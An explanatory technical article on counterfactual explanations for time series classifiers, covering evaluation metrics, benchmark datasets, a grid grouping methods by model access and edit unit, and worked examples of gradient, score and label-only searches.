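# Counterfactual explanation methods for time series, grouped by model access and by what they change in the input

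## What a counterfactual explanation of a time series classifier is

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a heartbeat trace or a day of electricity demand. A time series classifier is a model that assigns each sequence to one of a fixed set of classes. A counterfactual explanation of the classifier's output is a changed version of the input, usually close to the original, that the same classifier assigns to a different, chosen class. Comparing the two series shows which differences were enough to change the classification.

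*Explainable time series tweaking via irreversible and reversible temporal transformations* (Karlsson, Rebane and colleagues, 2018) gives an early example. A classifier labels a patient's electrocardiogram (ECG) abnormal, and the explanation is an altered version of that curve that the classifier labels normal. A doctor can overlay the two curves to see where they differ. The example in *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Delaney, Greene and Keane, 2020) starts instead from a normal heartbeat and shows a cardiologist what the trace would have to look like for the model to classify it as a heart attack.

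Both curves describe the classifier, and they describe the heart only as far as the classifier is right about hearts. If a model relies on an electrode artefact, a counterfactual may remove the artefact without representing a healthier patient. Karlsson and colleagues hoped that practitioners would use such changes to move a case from "sick" to "healthy", which is a much stronger use than explaining the classifier. Schlegel and Seidl (2026) point out in *What-If Explanations Over Time* that this kind of advice has to correspond to an intervention somebody could carry out, and nobody can intervene on past measurements.

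### The formal statement

The input X is a grid of numbers with C channels (one for each sensor or variable) and T time points. A single-lead ECG has C = 1. The Heartbeat dataset, a common benchmark, has 61 channels and 405 time points, so each input holds 24,705 numbers that a method could change.

The classifier f maps X to a predicted class f(X), usually by computing a probability for every class and picking the class with the largest. For a target class y′ that differs from f(X), a counterfactual is a series X′ of the same size for which f(X′) = y′ and c(X, X′), some measure of the size of the change, is small. Karlsson and colleagues used Euclidean distance for c. They also proved that the problem they studied, with a forest of decision trees as the classifier, is NP-hard. Practical methods therefore find a small change but rarely guarantee that it is the smallest.

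When a classifier has more than two classes, someone has to choose the target class, and the choice affects how hard it is to find a counterfactual. In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Interpretability in Deep Learning Models for Time Series Classification*, Kan, Rezaei and Liu (2024) always chose the class with the second-highest probability, which is presumably easy to reach.

### Why a series is not a row in a table

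Counterfactual explanations were first developed for tabular data. If the income in a loan application is raised and the age is left alone, the result is still a possible applicant. But raising one sample in a smooth stretch of a heartbeat recording creates a spike that no heart produces. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues, 2026) explains that neighbouring values in a series depend on each other in time, unlike the entries of a standard table row. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) therefore requires a changed series to keep its trends, continuity and recurring patterns.

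Meaning also tends to lie in shapes. A cardiologist learns nothing from a single value of 0.7 but may learn a good deal from a dip of a certain width after a peak. Delaney and colleagues therefore argue that a good counterfactual changes one contiguous segment. Their coffee example treats a light spectrum as the series and Arabica and Robusta beans as the classes. The counterfactual changes the part of the spectrum that carries information about caffeine. Some classifiers build on the same idea through shapelets, which are short subsequences typical of one class.

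Changes must also be consistent across channels. Three accelerometer axes on one wrist record one movement, so changing a single axis can describe a movement that no arm could make. According to Schlegel and Seidl, most current methods do not guarantee this consistency and rely on the classifier to penalise impossible combinations, but training a classifier only to separate classes does not specifically teach it to do so.

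The argument from shapes is weaker on benchmark data than it seems. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that applied one fixed shuffle of the time points to every series, which destroys all local shape. Accuracy barely changed on roughly a third of 112 standard datasets. A classifier that does equally well on shuffled data may be relying on values at fixed positions, and a counterfactual that changes a few scattered points could accurately explain such a classifier, however odd it looks. In some datasets, a single point also represents an event. Kan and colleagues mention Earthquakes, whose series consist of isolated peaks and zeros.

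### The benchmark archives

Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from two public collections. The UCR archive, from the University of California, Riverside, began in 2002 with 16 datasets. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) describes its growth to 128 datasets, all with a single channel and most rescaled so that each series has mean zero and unit standard deviation. The UEA archive, from the University of East Anglia, followed in 2018 with 30 multichannel datasets. Middlehurst and colleagues expanded it to 133 in 2026 and renamed it Multiverse.

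The archives make results comparable, but the labels need checking before anyone interprets a counterfactual. Swelam and colleagues traced all 128 UCR datasets to their origins and judged that 52 pose no real prediction problem. In 41 the test set is not independent of the training set, and for 65 there is too little information to check fully. The ECG dataset ECGFiveDays contains heartbeats from a single person, labelled by which of two dates they come from. A counterfactual there shows how a heartbeat would have to change to be classified as coming from the other date. The dataset may still be a good test of an algorithm, but its counterfactuals have no clinical meaning.

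### Three tools that recur

Dynamic time warping (DTW) is a distance that tolerates differences in timing. Euclidean distance compares the first point of one series with the first point of the other, the second with the second, and so on, so two identical peaks a few steps apart count as a large difference. DTW may match point i of one series with point j of the other. The matching has to move forward through both series, and among all permitted matchings DTW takes the one with the smallest total mismatch. For squared differences, a table of partial costs finds it:

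D(i, j) = (aᵢ − bⱼ)² + min{ D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) }

The last cell of the table holds the total cost. A warping window limits how far apart i and j can be. A window of zero gives the Euclidean distance. Dau and colleagues say that most problems need a window of no more than 20 percent of the series length. If the series has several channels, one can use the same matching for all of them or a separate matching for each.

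The nearest unlike neighbour of X is the closest series in a reference set, usually the training data, that belongs to a different class. If the classifier puts that neighbour in the target class, it is already a counterfactual, and it is realistic because it is a recorded series. It usually differs from X almost everywhere, which makes it a poor explanation but a good baseline. Many methods copy only part of it into X.

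An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a series into a short vector, the latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the series from that code. The two are trained to make the rebuilt series close to the original across a dataset, so they learn the patterns common in that dataset. A counterfactual method can change the latent code instead of the raw values and use the decoder to produce the new series. An evaluator can also measure how badly the autoencoder rebuilds a finished counterfactual.

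### How to measure a counterfactual

Validity is the share of counterfactuals that receive the intended label, calculated as the number of cases where f(X′) = y′ divided by the number of inputs. Some software uses a looser definition. For example, tscf-eval, a library for scoring counterfactuals of time series, counts any change of prediction as valid. The two definitions are equivalent for two classes but can differ for more.

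Proximity is how small the total change is. Let δ(c, t) = |X′(c, t) − X(c, t)| be the size of the change in channel c at time t. The usual distances are

L1 = Σ δ(c, t)  L2 = √( Σ δ(c, t)² )  L∞ = max δ(c, t)

and they can disagree badly. Take a series of 100 points. Raising every point by 0.1 gives L1 = 10, L2 = 1 and L∞ = 0.1. Raising one point by 1 gives L1 = 1, L2 = 1 and L∞ = 1. L2 cannot separate a faint overall shift from a spike, L1 prefers the spike, and only L∞ penalises it. None of the three registers how the changes lie in time, which is why Schlegel and Seidl recommend DTW as an additional distance. It has its own blind spot. In Chinatown, a UCR dataset of hourly pedestrian counts, a peak at noon and a peak at three in the afternoon may mean different things, and DTW with a wide window treats them as nearly equal.

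Delaney and colleagues divide the distance from X to X′ by the distance from X to its nearest unlike neighbour, so a value below 1 means X′ is closer to X than that real series is. This makes results easier to compare across datasets. Lower is better for this ratio, but the direction varies between proximity scores. For example, tscf-eval reports 1/(1 + distance), where higher is better.

Sparsity is how few values change. The standard measure, L0, counts the grid positions where δ(c, t) is not zero, and most papers divide it by C×T to get a fraction. For tabular data, a rule of thumb based on psychology is that an explanation should change at most two features. Delaney and colleagues call a simple application of this rule to time series untenable. A change to two points out of several hundred is either invisible or looks like a glitch.

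Sparsity does not show whether the changed time points are adjacent. Contiguity does, by counting segments, where a segment is an unbroken run of changed points. Fifteen changed points in a series of 150 give a sparsity of 0.1 whether they form one run or are all isolated, but the segment count is 1 in the first case and 15 in the second.

Realism, which many papers call plausibility, is how much X′ resembles series that could occur. It has no agreed formula, but the most common tests are outlier detectors fitted to real data. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags cases that are isolated after few splits, the local outlier factor flags cases in sparser surroundings than their neighbours, and a one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the data and flags anything outside it. For a single set of counterfactuals on CBF, a simulated UCR dataset, Delaney and colleagues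 found that the local outlier factor flagged none, the isolation forest 9 percent, and the one-class support vector machine 50 percent. Because the detectors disagree this much, a realism figure means little unless the detector is named. The same experiments led them to reject proximity as a substitute for realism, since a series can be very close to a real heartbeat and still contain an unrealistic spike.

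The second common test is autoencoder reconstruction error, because an autoencoder tends to distort series unlike its training data. Kan and colleagues avoided it because many benchmark datasets are small, which makes an autoencoder hard to tune. They took the classifier's last-layer representation of X′, averaged its squared distance to the five nearest training series, and divided by the same average for the training series. A value around 1 means that X′ lies about as close to the data as real series do. The measure takes little compute, but it relies on the representation of the classifier being explained, so it does not penalize a counterfactual for oddities that the classifier ignores. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) instead builds realism into the search by aligning X′ with series of the target class under soft-DTW, a smoothed, differentiable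 form of DTW.

Papers measure computation either in seconds per counterfactual or in queries, which are evaluations of the model on candidate inputs. Seconds depend on the hardware, and query counts omit any work done outside the model. Both measures can also omit preparation, so a method that first spends hours mining shapelets or training an autoencoder may look fast per explanation. Kan and colleagues left shapelet mining out of their timings because it happens once per dataset, under an adjustable time limit.

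### Why the raw count of changed points misleads

Of these measures, L0 fails most plainly. Kan and colleagues show this on GunPoint, a UCR dataset for which the archive's curators had two actors either draw a replica gun or point a finger. Each series records the horizontal position of the hand over 150 time points. The counterfactual comes from a method that adjusts every value separately by numerical optimisation. On the plot, it differs from the original only at time steps 50 and 82. Its L0, as a fraction, is 1.0 because all 150 points have moved, 148 of them by too little to see. The raw segment count is too low. It is 1, because all the changed points are adjacent, even though the plot shows two separate changes.

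Their remedy is to count only changes that a viewer could notice:

thresholded L0 = (number of positions where δ(c, t) ≥ τ × range(X)) / (C×T)

Here range(X) is the difference between the largest and smallest values of the original series. The paper prints the formula without the division, but its reported values include it. With τ at 0.1 percent, the GunPoint example drops from 1.0 to 2/150, or 0.013. For the benchmark, the paper sets τ at 0.25 percent because a default plot is about 1,440 pixels high and a line is 2 pixels wide, so curves less than 2 pixels apart overlap. The choice is sensible but a little arbitrary. Because the threshold scales with the range, one tall peak in the original series raises the threshold for every other point.

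Counting the changed segments requires the same threshold, plus a rule for ignoring short gaps. When a counterfactual replaces the whole series with its nearest unlike neighbour, the change falls below the threshold wherever the two curves cross, which splits one segment into several. One GunPoint case was counted as three segments for this reason. Kan and colleagues ignore gaps of up to 1 percent of the series length, which brings the count back to one.

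Ignoring the small changes is only fair if they do no work, and sometimes they do all of it. The sensitivity test checks this directly. Build a third series X″ that takes its values from X′ wherever the change reaches the threshold and from the original X everywhere else, then run the classifier on it:

sensitivity = 1 if f(X″) ≠ f(X′), and 0 otherwise

In another GunPoint case, the counterfactual visibly changes the falling edge of the movement and a stretch near the end. It also changes the value at time step 35 by an imperceptible amount. Restoring the original value at that step returns the classifier to its original label. The two visible changes therefore do not flip the label on their own, although anyone who studied the plot would have credited them with the flip.

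## How the methods are grouped by model access and by what they change

Schlegel and Seidl list 26 methods for producing counterfactuals. Several reviews have sorted such methods, each by a different property, so one method can end up in three unrelated groups.

### The published groupings

*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (Verma et al., 2020) reviews methods for tables and images and records how much of the model each one needs: the complete internals, gradients, or only the prediction function. A gradient measures how the model's output changes with each input value. Methods that use an exact solver or work through the nodes of a decision tree need the complete internals. Gradient methods work only on differentiable models such as neural networks, while methods that need only the prediction function work on any model. Of the 29 algorithms in the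 review's main table, ten need only the prediction function, nine need gradients, eight need the complete internals, and two can use either gradients or the prediction function. The review does not group methods by what they change. That grouping would separate few methods for tabular data, where the change is nearly always to a feature.

In *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification*, Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022) group methods by whether the user sees scores for time points, a segment, or a whole series. This suits a survey that also covers heatmaps and other explanations. But a counterfactual is a whole series whichever part of it has changed, so the whole-series group, called "instance-based", contains very different methods. Native Guide, from Delaney and colleagues, copies a segment of the nearest unlike neighbour into the input. CoMTE, which Ates, Aksar and colleagues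 (2020) introduced in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data*, copies whole channels. Shapelet-forest tweaking, from Karlsson and colleagues, edits the input until the forest predicts another class. LASTS generates counterfactuals in the latent space of an autoencoder, but it is in the segment group because its final output is a set of rules about which shapelets a series must or must not contain.

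Kan and colleagues divide methods into two groups. Heuristic methods follow fixed rules, such as replacing a longer and longer segment until the predicted class changes, and optimisation-based methods minimise a loss function. The distinction is not always clear. Kan and colleagues classify CoMTE as heuristic, although they also print the loss function it minimises, while Schlegel and Seidl classify it as optimisation-based.

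Schlegel and Seidl group the methods into six families: optimisation-based, evolutionary, instance-based, latent space, segment-based and hybrid. They say the grouping is based on how a method generates counterfactuals and what structural constraints it places on the series. The family names mix these two principles. "Optimisation-based" and "evolutionary" describe a search procedure, "latent space" and "segment-based" describe what changes, and "instance-based" describes where the new values come from. "Hybrid" covers combinations.

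Sub-SpaCE is the clearest example of overlap between the families. Refoyo and Luengo (2025) describe it in their paper on its successor, *Multi-SpaCE*. It fits three of the six families because it runs a genetic algorithm, changes segments, and fills them with values from the nearest unlike neighbour. Schlegel and Seidl classify it as evolutionary. They classify shapelet-forest tweaking as optimisation, although it edits segments, and Native Guide as instance-based, although it replaces a segment.

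The six families help readers navigate the literature, but they are poor categories for comparing methods. If evolutionary methods beat segment-based ones in a test, the cause could be the search procedure or the choice of what to change, and the result would not show which.

### A grid with two axes

Recording what a method needs from the model separately from what it changes in the input makes the grouping clearer. With gradient access, the explainer can differentiate through the model. With score access, it can send inputs to the model and read the class probabilities. With label-only access, it can read only the predicted class. Gradient access normally includes score access, and scores give the label, so each row of the table below lists the minimum access a method needs. The last row is for methods that read other internal parts of the model. Native Guide reads the weights of a neural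 network, and shapelet-forest tweaking reads the tests in the decision trees.

The columns give the edit unit, which is what a method changes: time points, channels, segments or a latent code. Assigning it takes some judgement. For Multi-SpaCE, "segments" is a better description than "time points". It stores its changes as a mask, a grid of ones and zeros with an entry for every value in the series, but its mutations lengthen, shorten or remove whole runs of ones, and its objectives penalise the number of runs.

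Several of the methods that change time points derive from a 2017 method by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, which adjusts every value to minimise a loss with one term for the target class and one for the distance from the input. The method normally uses gradients, but Delaney and colleagues ran it with Nelder–Mead, which compares loss values and needs no derivatives, so it appears in two rows. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* adds soft-DTW alignment to a loss of this kind. CELS (for one channel) and *M-CELS* (2024, for several channels) learn how far to move each value towards the nearest unlike neighbour. TSEvo evolves a population of candidate series.

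Among the segment methods, SG-CF and TimeX limit a Wachter-style search to chosen segments. SETS swaps shapelets, MG-CF inserts motifs (recurring patterns typical of a class), and DiscoX replaces discords, the segments that least resemble anything in the target class. AB-CF replaces the segments it ranks as most informative, and *UniCoMTE* (2025) replaces selected variables over selected time intervals.

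LatentCF++ changes the latent code of an autoencoder, and Glacier can change either the latent code or the raw values. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* trains a policy network that outputs a new latent code for any input.

| Minimum access | Time points | Channels | Segments | Latent codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Wachter†, soft-DTW alignment, CELS†, M-CELS†, Glacier on raw values† | none | SG-CF†, TimeX† | LatentCF++†, Glacier on latent codes† |
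| Scores | Wachter with Nelder–Mead, TSEvo† | CoMTE | Sub-SpaCE, Multi-SpaCE, AB-CF†, UniCoMTE | none |
| Labels only | none | none | SETS†, MG-CF†, DiscoX† | policy learning |
| Other internals | none | none | Native Guide, shapelet-forest tweaking | none |

A dagger marks a placement based on another paper's description of the method, and some of these placements are inferences. Other researchers describe SG-CF, TimeX, LatentCF++ and Glacier as minimising a loss, which is usually done by following gradients, but the Nelder–Mead case shows that it can be done without them. SETS, MG-CF and DiscoX are in the label-only row because the descriptions by Kan and colleagues and by Refoyo and Luengo do not include class probabilities in the procedure. TSEvo could also go one column further right, since it recombines candidates by exchanging time windows.

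Eleven of the twenty methods change segments, and only CoMTE changes whole channels. One likely reason is that researchers develop many methods on the single-channel UCR datasets, where swapping the channel replaces the whole series. Swapping is also a yes-or-no decision, so there is no gradient to follow unless the method allows partial swaps. The empty cell for methods that change channels and need only labels is harder to explain. Six channels give only 63 sets to try, and a label is enough to check each one. Exhaustive search does become infeasible on data with many channels, such as the supercomputer sample with 199 metrics that Ates and colleagues show.

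The empty cell for time points and labels is less surprising, because a method would have to adjust hundreds of values and would learn something only when the predicted class flipped. The cell for latent codes and scores may be empty only because of loose terminology. LASTS changes latent codes with a genetic algorithm, and the "A" in its name stands for "agnostic", which suggests that it needs no gradients but leaves unclear whether it needs scores or only labels.

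### What "black box" means

The same problem affects the term "black box". Ates and colleagues use it for a classifier that returns class probabilities but gives no access to weights or gradients. CoMTE needs these probabilities because its greedy search continues until the probability of the target class reaches a threshold, which they set at 0.95. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* also calls its classifier a black box, but its method uses only the predicted class. A candidate's reward is 1 if the classifier assigns it the target label and 0 otherwise.

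The general reviews do not separate black-box methods that receive probabilities from those that receive only labels. Verma and colleagues put every method that uses only the prediction function in one black-box category. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) defines black-box access as sending inputs and receiving "the corresponding output", which could be a probability or a label.

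People also commonly use "black box" more loosely, to mean a model that is hard to understand. This usage isn't wrong, but it doesn't indicate whether a method needs access to the model's internals. Karlsson and colleagues call the random shapelet forest a black-box classifier, though their algorithm reads every tree in it. Delaney and colleagues call their convolutional network a black box, though they take importance weights from inside it.

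If a hospital buys an ECG classifier that displays only "normal" or "abnormal", the policy-learning method could work with it, but CoMTE, Sub-SpaCE and Multi-SpaCE could not, although their papers present all three as methods for black-box models.

Theissler and colleagues call a method "model-agnostic" only if it can explain any type of classifier, including private software. They rejected the label for a contrastive method by Labaien and colleagues, which had been reported as model-agnostic, because it relies on a particular kind of recurrent network and an autoencoder.

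### Methods that strain the grid

Native Guide is the most awkward case. Delaney and colleagues describe it as model-agnostic, while Kan and colleagues state that it needs the model's weights and applies only where class activation maps work. A class activation map scores each time point by its contribution to a class. If Aₖ(t) is the output of filter k in the network's last convolutional layer at time t, and wₖ is the weight that connects that filter to the class, then

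importance(t) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(t)

Native Guide uses these scores to decide which segment to replace. Computing them requires the weights, the filter outputs, and a network that averages each filter's output over time before the final layer.

Both descriptions are defensible because Native Guide's components can be replaced. Delaney and colleagues note that SHAP can supply the importance scores in place of class activation maps. SHAP estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction, and in its general form it needs only class probabilities. However, Delaney and colleagues report experiments only with a convolutional network and class activation maps. They mention finding counterfactuals for other classifiers but give no results, so there is little evidence for the model-agnostic version.

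They also describe a variant without importance scores, which blends the input with its nearest unlike neighbour by a weighted average under DTW. This variant changes the whole series and in principle uses the model only to check the label, so it would belong in the empty cell for time points and labels. It avoids the difficulty of that cell because it adjusts a single number, the neighbour's weight in the blend.

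*M-CELS* uses the blending variant as its "Native Guide" baseline, on multichannel data, whereas Kan and colleagues use class activation maps and limit the method to single-channel data. A Native Guide score from one comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform in the other.

Sub-SpaCE belongs in the score row only if the user picks an attribution method that works by sampling. Attribution methods rate how important each input value is, and Sub-SpaCE's genetic algorithm starts from masks that favour the time points rated as important. Theissler and colleagues list attribution methods that work by sampling, such as SHAP and LIME, and others that need gradients, such as Integrated Gradients. Multi-SpaCE starts from random masks, so it needs only class probabilities.

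The sources disagree about how AB-CF works. Schlegel and Seidl write that it uses attention mechanisms inside neural classifiers, which would require access to the model's internals. *M-CELS* and Refoyo and Luengo both write that it ranks segments by the entropy of the class probabilities, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. Calculating this entropy requires only the model's scores. The table follows the entropy account because two independent descriptions agree on it and the name, short for "attention-based counterfactual", could easily have caused the confusion.

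Shapelet-forest tweaking needs complete access to the model but doesn't use gradients. Each internal node of a tree tests whether some part of the series lies within a threshold distance of a shapelet. A small change to the series usually changes none of the test results, so the derivative of the prediction is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for changing the series. The tree's paths are more informative because they list the combinations of conditions that lead to the target class, whereas a gradient describes only the model's behavior near the input. The algorithm is specific to shapelet forests.

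### Requirements that neither axis shows

Methods in the same cell can differ in what else they need, which is most often training data. Native Guide, CELS, M-CELS, Sub-SpaCE and Multi-SpaCE rely on the nearest unlike neighbour, and soft-DTW alignment uses ten neighbours from the target class by default. CoMTE takes its replacement channels only from training series that the model classifies correctly, so it also needs the true labels. Even Wachter's method usually needs some data, because its standard distance divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of spread estimated from data. Schlegel and Seidl name one method, CFWoT, that can edit segments without any training data.

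Some methods need access to the training series, which can be harder to get than access to the model. In a hospital, the training series are patients' records, and someone allowed to query the classifier may have no right to see them. An explanation that copies a segment or channel from one of these records discloses part of another patient's data.

Many methods also require training an auxiliary model first, including some that don't change latent codes. Multi-SpaCE never changes a latent code, but it uses an autoencoder to score how realistic its candidates are. Time-CF, one of Schlegel and Seidl's hybrids, replaces segments with pieces of artificial series from a TimeGAN, a generative network for time series. The policy-learning method needs both an autoencoder and a long training phase in which every step sends a candidate to the classifier. It needs only the classifier's labels, but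 it must query the classifier many times before producing its first explanation.

Small benchmark datasets are a problem for autoencoders that only score realism, and a bigger problem when the decoder produces the counterfactual. The 13 datasets in *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* include Chinatown, with 20 training series, and TwoLeadECG, with 23.

The most demanding requirement is control over how the classifier is trained. CounTS builds the counterfactual mechanism into the predictive model, with separate latent factors for what may and may not change. It explains its own predictions, so a user cannot apply it to an existing classifier. Theissler and colleagues classify all such built-in explanations as model-specific. When Native Guide uses class activation maps, it has a milder version of this requirement, because the classifier must have been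 built with an architecture that supports them.

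## How a search works with gradients, with scores and with labels

A classifier small enough to work out by hand shows what each kind of access is worth. Its input is a single channel of four time points, and it computes

score(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), w = (1, 2, −1, 0) and b = −2

The score is the probability of the target class. The label flips at the decision boundary, the set of inputs where z = w·x + b equals 0 and the score is 0.5. For the input x = (0, 0, 1, 0), z is −3 and the score is 0.047, so a counterfactual has to raise z by 3.

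### Gradients

The derivative of the score with respect to the input is score × (1 − score) × w, which equals (0.045, 0.090, −0.045, 0) at x. Raising the second point therefore increases the score twice as much as raising the first by the same small amount. Lowering the third point also increases the score, and changing the fourth has no effect.

Adding k times w to the input raises z by k(1² + 2² + 1²) = 6k, so k = 0.5 is enough to reach the boundary. The change is (0.5, 1, −0.5, 0), and its L2 distance of 1.22 is the smallest that reaches the boundary. In practice a method goes slightly further, because the two classes tie on the boundary.

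Raising only the second point by 1.5 also brings z to 0. This change is sparser, since it edits one point instead of three, but it is farther from the original in L2, at 1.5. In L1 it is closer, at 1.5 compared with 2 for the three edits. The gradient is the same in both cases, so the distance in the loss function determines which counterfactual the search finds.

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so the search has to recompute the gradient after every small step. It does this with a backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back through the layers to get the slope for every input value at once. A backward pass takes about as much computation as a few evaluations of the model, whether the series has four values or 5,000.

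### Scores

Without gradients, an explainer can test the points one at a time. Raising each point of x by 1 in turn gives scores of 0.119, 0.269, 0.018 and 0.047, compared with 0.047 for x. These five queries are enough to find that the second point raises the score most. Raising that point in steps of 0.5 then gives scores of 0.119, 0.269 and 0.5, and the third step reaches the sparse counterfactual.

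With a much smaller test step, the same five queries estimate the gradient:

slope at point i ≈ [score(x + ε·eᵢ) − score(x)] / ε

Here eᵢ is a series with a 1 at position i and zeros elsewhere. With ε = 0.01, this finite difference gives 0.091 for the second point, and the exact slope is 0.090.

Estimating one gradient takes C×T + 1 queries for a series with C channels of T points, which is 5,001 queries for 10 channels of 500 points. tscf-eval's *Counterfactuals Module*, the documentation of the library's methods, lists a limit of 300 steps for Glacier. A search of that length would need about 1.5 million queries to estimate its gradients for this series, compared with 300 backward passes if it had gradient access. Central differences, which test each value both upwards and downwards, are more accurate but need 10,000 queries per gradient.

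Small test steps can also fail when a service rounds its scores. With rounding to two decimals, x and the version with ε = 0.01 both score 0.05, so the estimated slope is zero. The coarse test with steps of 1 still ranks the second point first after rounding.

### Labels

If the same classifier returns only labels, all five queries return the original class, because raising any single point by less than 1.5 doesn't change the label. The label changes only at the boundary, so its slope is zero everywhere else. The explainer can learn from a label which side of the boundary a candidate is on, but not how far it is from the boundary.

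A label-only search can get around this by starting from two series with different labels. Take n = (0, 2, 0, 1), a neighbour from the target class with a score of 0.88. The blend (1 − λ)x + λn is x at λ = 0 and n at λ = 1, so the label must flip somewhere in between. Bisection finds the place by testing the middle of the interval and keeping the half whose ends have different labels:

| λ | Label | Remaining interval |
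|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | original | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | target | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | target | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 0.5625 | original | 0.5625 to 0.625 |

After seven queries, the search has narrowed λ to between 0.594 and 0.602, converging on 0.6. This matches the exact solution, since z = 5λ − 3 along the blend, which is zero at λ = 0.6. The counterfactual is (0, 1.2, 0.4, 0.6).

The search moved the fourth point by 0.6, even though the classifier does not use it, because the direction came from the neighbour. One more query shows that restoring this point to 0 leaves the label unchanged, so that edit can be undone, which reduces the L2 distance from 1.47 to 1.34. The edit to the third point must stay, because restoring that point would return the series to its original class.

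A search can also find the slope from labels alone, but this takes about ten queries per point, where a score needs one. Bisecting from x along one point at a time shows that the boundary lies at +3 for the first point, +1.5 for the second and −3 for the third, and that no change to the fourth reaches it. The reciprocals of these distances, with 0 for the fourth point, are proportional to w. On a curved boundary the distances only approximate the slope, and small changes to a series already on the boundary give a better estimate.

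| Search | Change to x | Values changed | L1 | L2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, smallest L2 | (0.5, 1, −0.5, 0) | 3 | 2.0 | 1.22 | one forward and one backward pass |
| Scores, best single point | (0, 1.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 8 queries |
| Labels, blend with neighbour | (0, 1.2, −0.6, 0.6) | 3 | 2.4 | 1.47 | 7 queries |

The label search needs no more queries than the score search because it adjusts only one number, λ. It would still need seven queries on a series of 5,000 values. The number of quantities a search adjusts can therefore affect its query count more than the type of access does. But adjusting only λ restricts the search to candidates on one line, and somebody has to supply the neighbour.

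The blending version of Native Guide in tscf-eval raises the neighbour's weight in steps of 0.01, which can take 100 queries. Bisection reaches a similar resolution in seven. But if the label changes more than once between the original series and the neighbour, bisection may find a change far from the original, while small steps are more likely to stop at the nearest one.

### Where gradients give no direction

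Suppose w and b in the example were ten times larger. Every input would keep its label, and the smallest change would still be (0.5, 1, −0.5, 0). But z at x would be −30, the score about 10⁻¹³, and the slopes about 10⁻¹². A score this close to 0 or 1 is saturated, meaning that small changes to the input barely move it. Saturation is a common problem because training a classifier usually rewards confident scores.

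Someone with access to the model's internals can differentiate z instead of the score, because the slope of z does not shrink. The explainer can also divide z by a number τ, called a temperature, before applying σ. With τ = 10, the steep classifier gives the same scores as the original one. tscf-eval sets the temperature automatically from the classifier's decision values, which are raw outputs like z. Its documentation recommends setting it manually to between 2 and 5 if counterfactuals for ROCKET, a classifier that computes its features with random convolutions, come back unchanged. Neither remedy works with a service that rounds probabilities to four decimals, because the service returns 0.0000 for x and everything near it, which makes its scores there no more useful than labels.

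Tree ensembles, such as the shapelet forest, have scores that are flat almost everywhere, and changing the temperature does not fix this. If each of 100 trees casts one vote, the score changes only in steps of 0.01. A larger edit, such as one to a whole segment or channel, can change many votes at once and move the score visibly, so score access is still useful for a forest if the edits are large enough. tscf-eval prints a warning and suggests CoMTE or Native Guide when a user gives a tree-based classifier to one of its gradient methods.

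### A gradient method that runs on scores

Schlegel and Seidl note that optimisation-based methods use either the classifier's gradients or approximations from its scores. The same method can use gradients in one implementation and scores in another. CELS, for example, is a gradient method that learns how far to move each value towards the nearest unlike neighbour. The tscf-eval implementation (*Source code for tscf_eval.counterfactuals.cels*) estimates the gradient by central differences on the probability function, without differentiating through the classifier.

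At each step, the code picks a random subset of positions in the candidate series. It raises and lowers the value at each position by ε, which is 1 percent of the average standard deviation of the reference data, and estimates the slope by dividing the difference between the two resulting scores by 2ε. It then multiplies this slope by the gap between the neighbour and the input, because CELS adjusts a blending weight at each position rather than the value itself.

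In the worked example, the slopes at x are (0.045, 0.090, −0.045, 0) and the gaps are (0, 2, −1, 1), so the products are (0, 0.18, 0.045, 0). The search therefore increases only the weights of the second and third points. It leaves the fourth point unchanged, whereas the label-only blend changed it for no benefit.

The documentation gives a default subset size of 50 values, but the source code samples at least half of the series unless the classifier uses a computationally intensive transform such as ROCKET's. For the 150 points of GunPoint, that means 75 positions and 151 queries per step, including one for the current candidate. A series with 10 channels of 500 points needs 5,001 queries per step, as many as a full one-sided gradient. The search stops once the target score has been at least 0.5 for 30 steps in a row, but the default limit is 5,000 steps, so the worst case for the 10-channel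 series is about 25 million queries.

If the estimated slope is practically zero, as it often is for a forest, the code pushes all the weights up equally. The method then works roughly like the label-only blend, but in slower steps. Next, the code rescales the weights to run from 0 to 1 and copies the neighbour's value wherever the weight is at least 0.5. Without a slope from the classifier, the differences between the weights come from their random starting values and a smoothness penalty. The result may therefore have the target label, but we can infer very little about the classifier from which points changed.

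The tscf-eval version of LatentCF++ differs even more from the published method. It uses no autoencoder and changes the raw values, so both its model access and its edit unit are different. A benchmark run with this library measures the library's versions, so its timings do not apply to originals that use backward passes.

### Greedy and population search

A greedy search tries all the available edits, keeps the best one, and repeats. Ranking the four points in the example was one round of this. The search can take few queries when the edits are larger. CoMTE, for example, swaps whole channels, and the version in tscf-eval tests each remaining channel in every round. For 10 channels, that takes at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 queries for each recorded series it borrows from, or 550 with the default of ten such series. A single finite-difference gradient for the same input takes about nine times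 as many.

Greedy search works poorly when edits change the score only in combination. Suppose a classifier's score for the target class rises only when two channels are both high. If both start low, no single swap changes the score, so the search has no basis for choosing its first edit.

Population search can cope with this because it keeps many candidates. In each generation it scores them, discards the weaker ones, and builds new candidates by combining and altering the rest, so one new candidate may contain both necessary edits. The tscf-eval version of TSEvo, which works this way, has a default population of 50 and runs for 100 generations. The whole search therefore takes about 5,000 queries, roughly as many as one finite-difference gradient on the ten-channel series. This number does not depend on the length of the series, although a longer series gives the search more to explore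 with the same number of queries.

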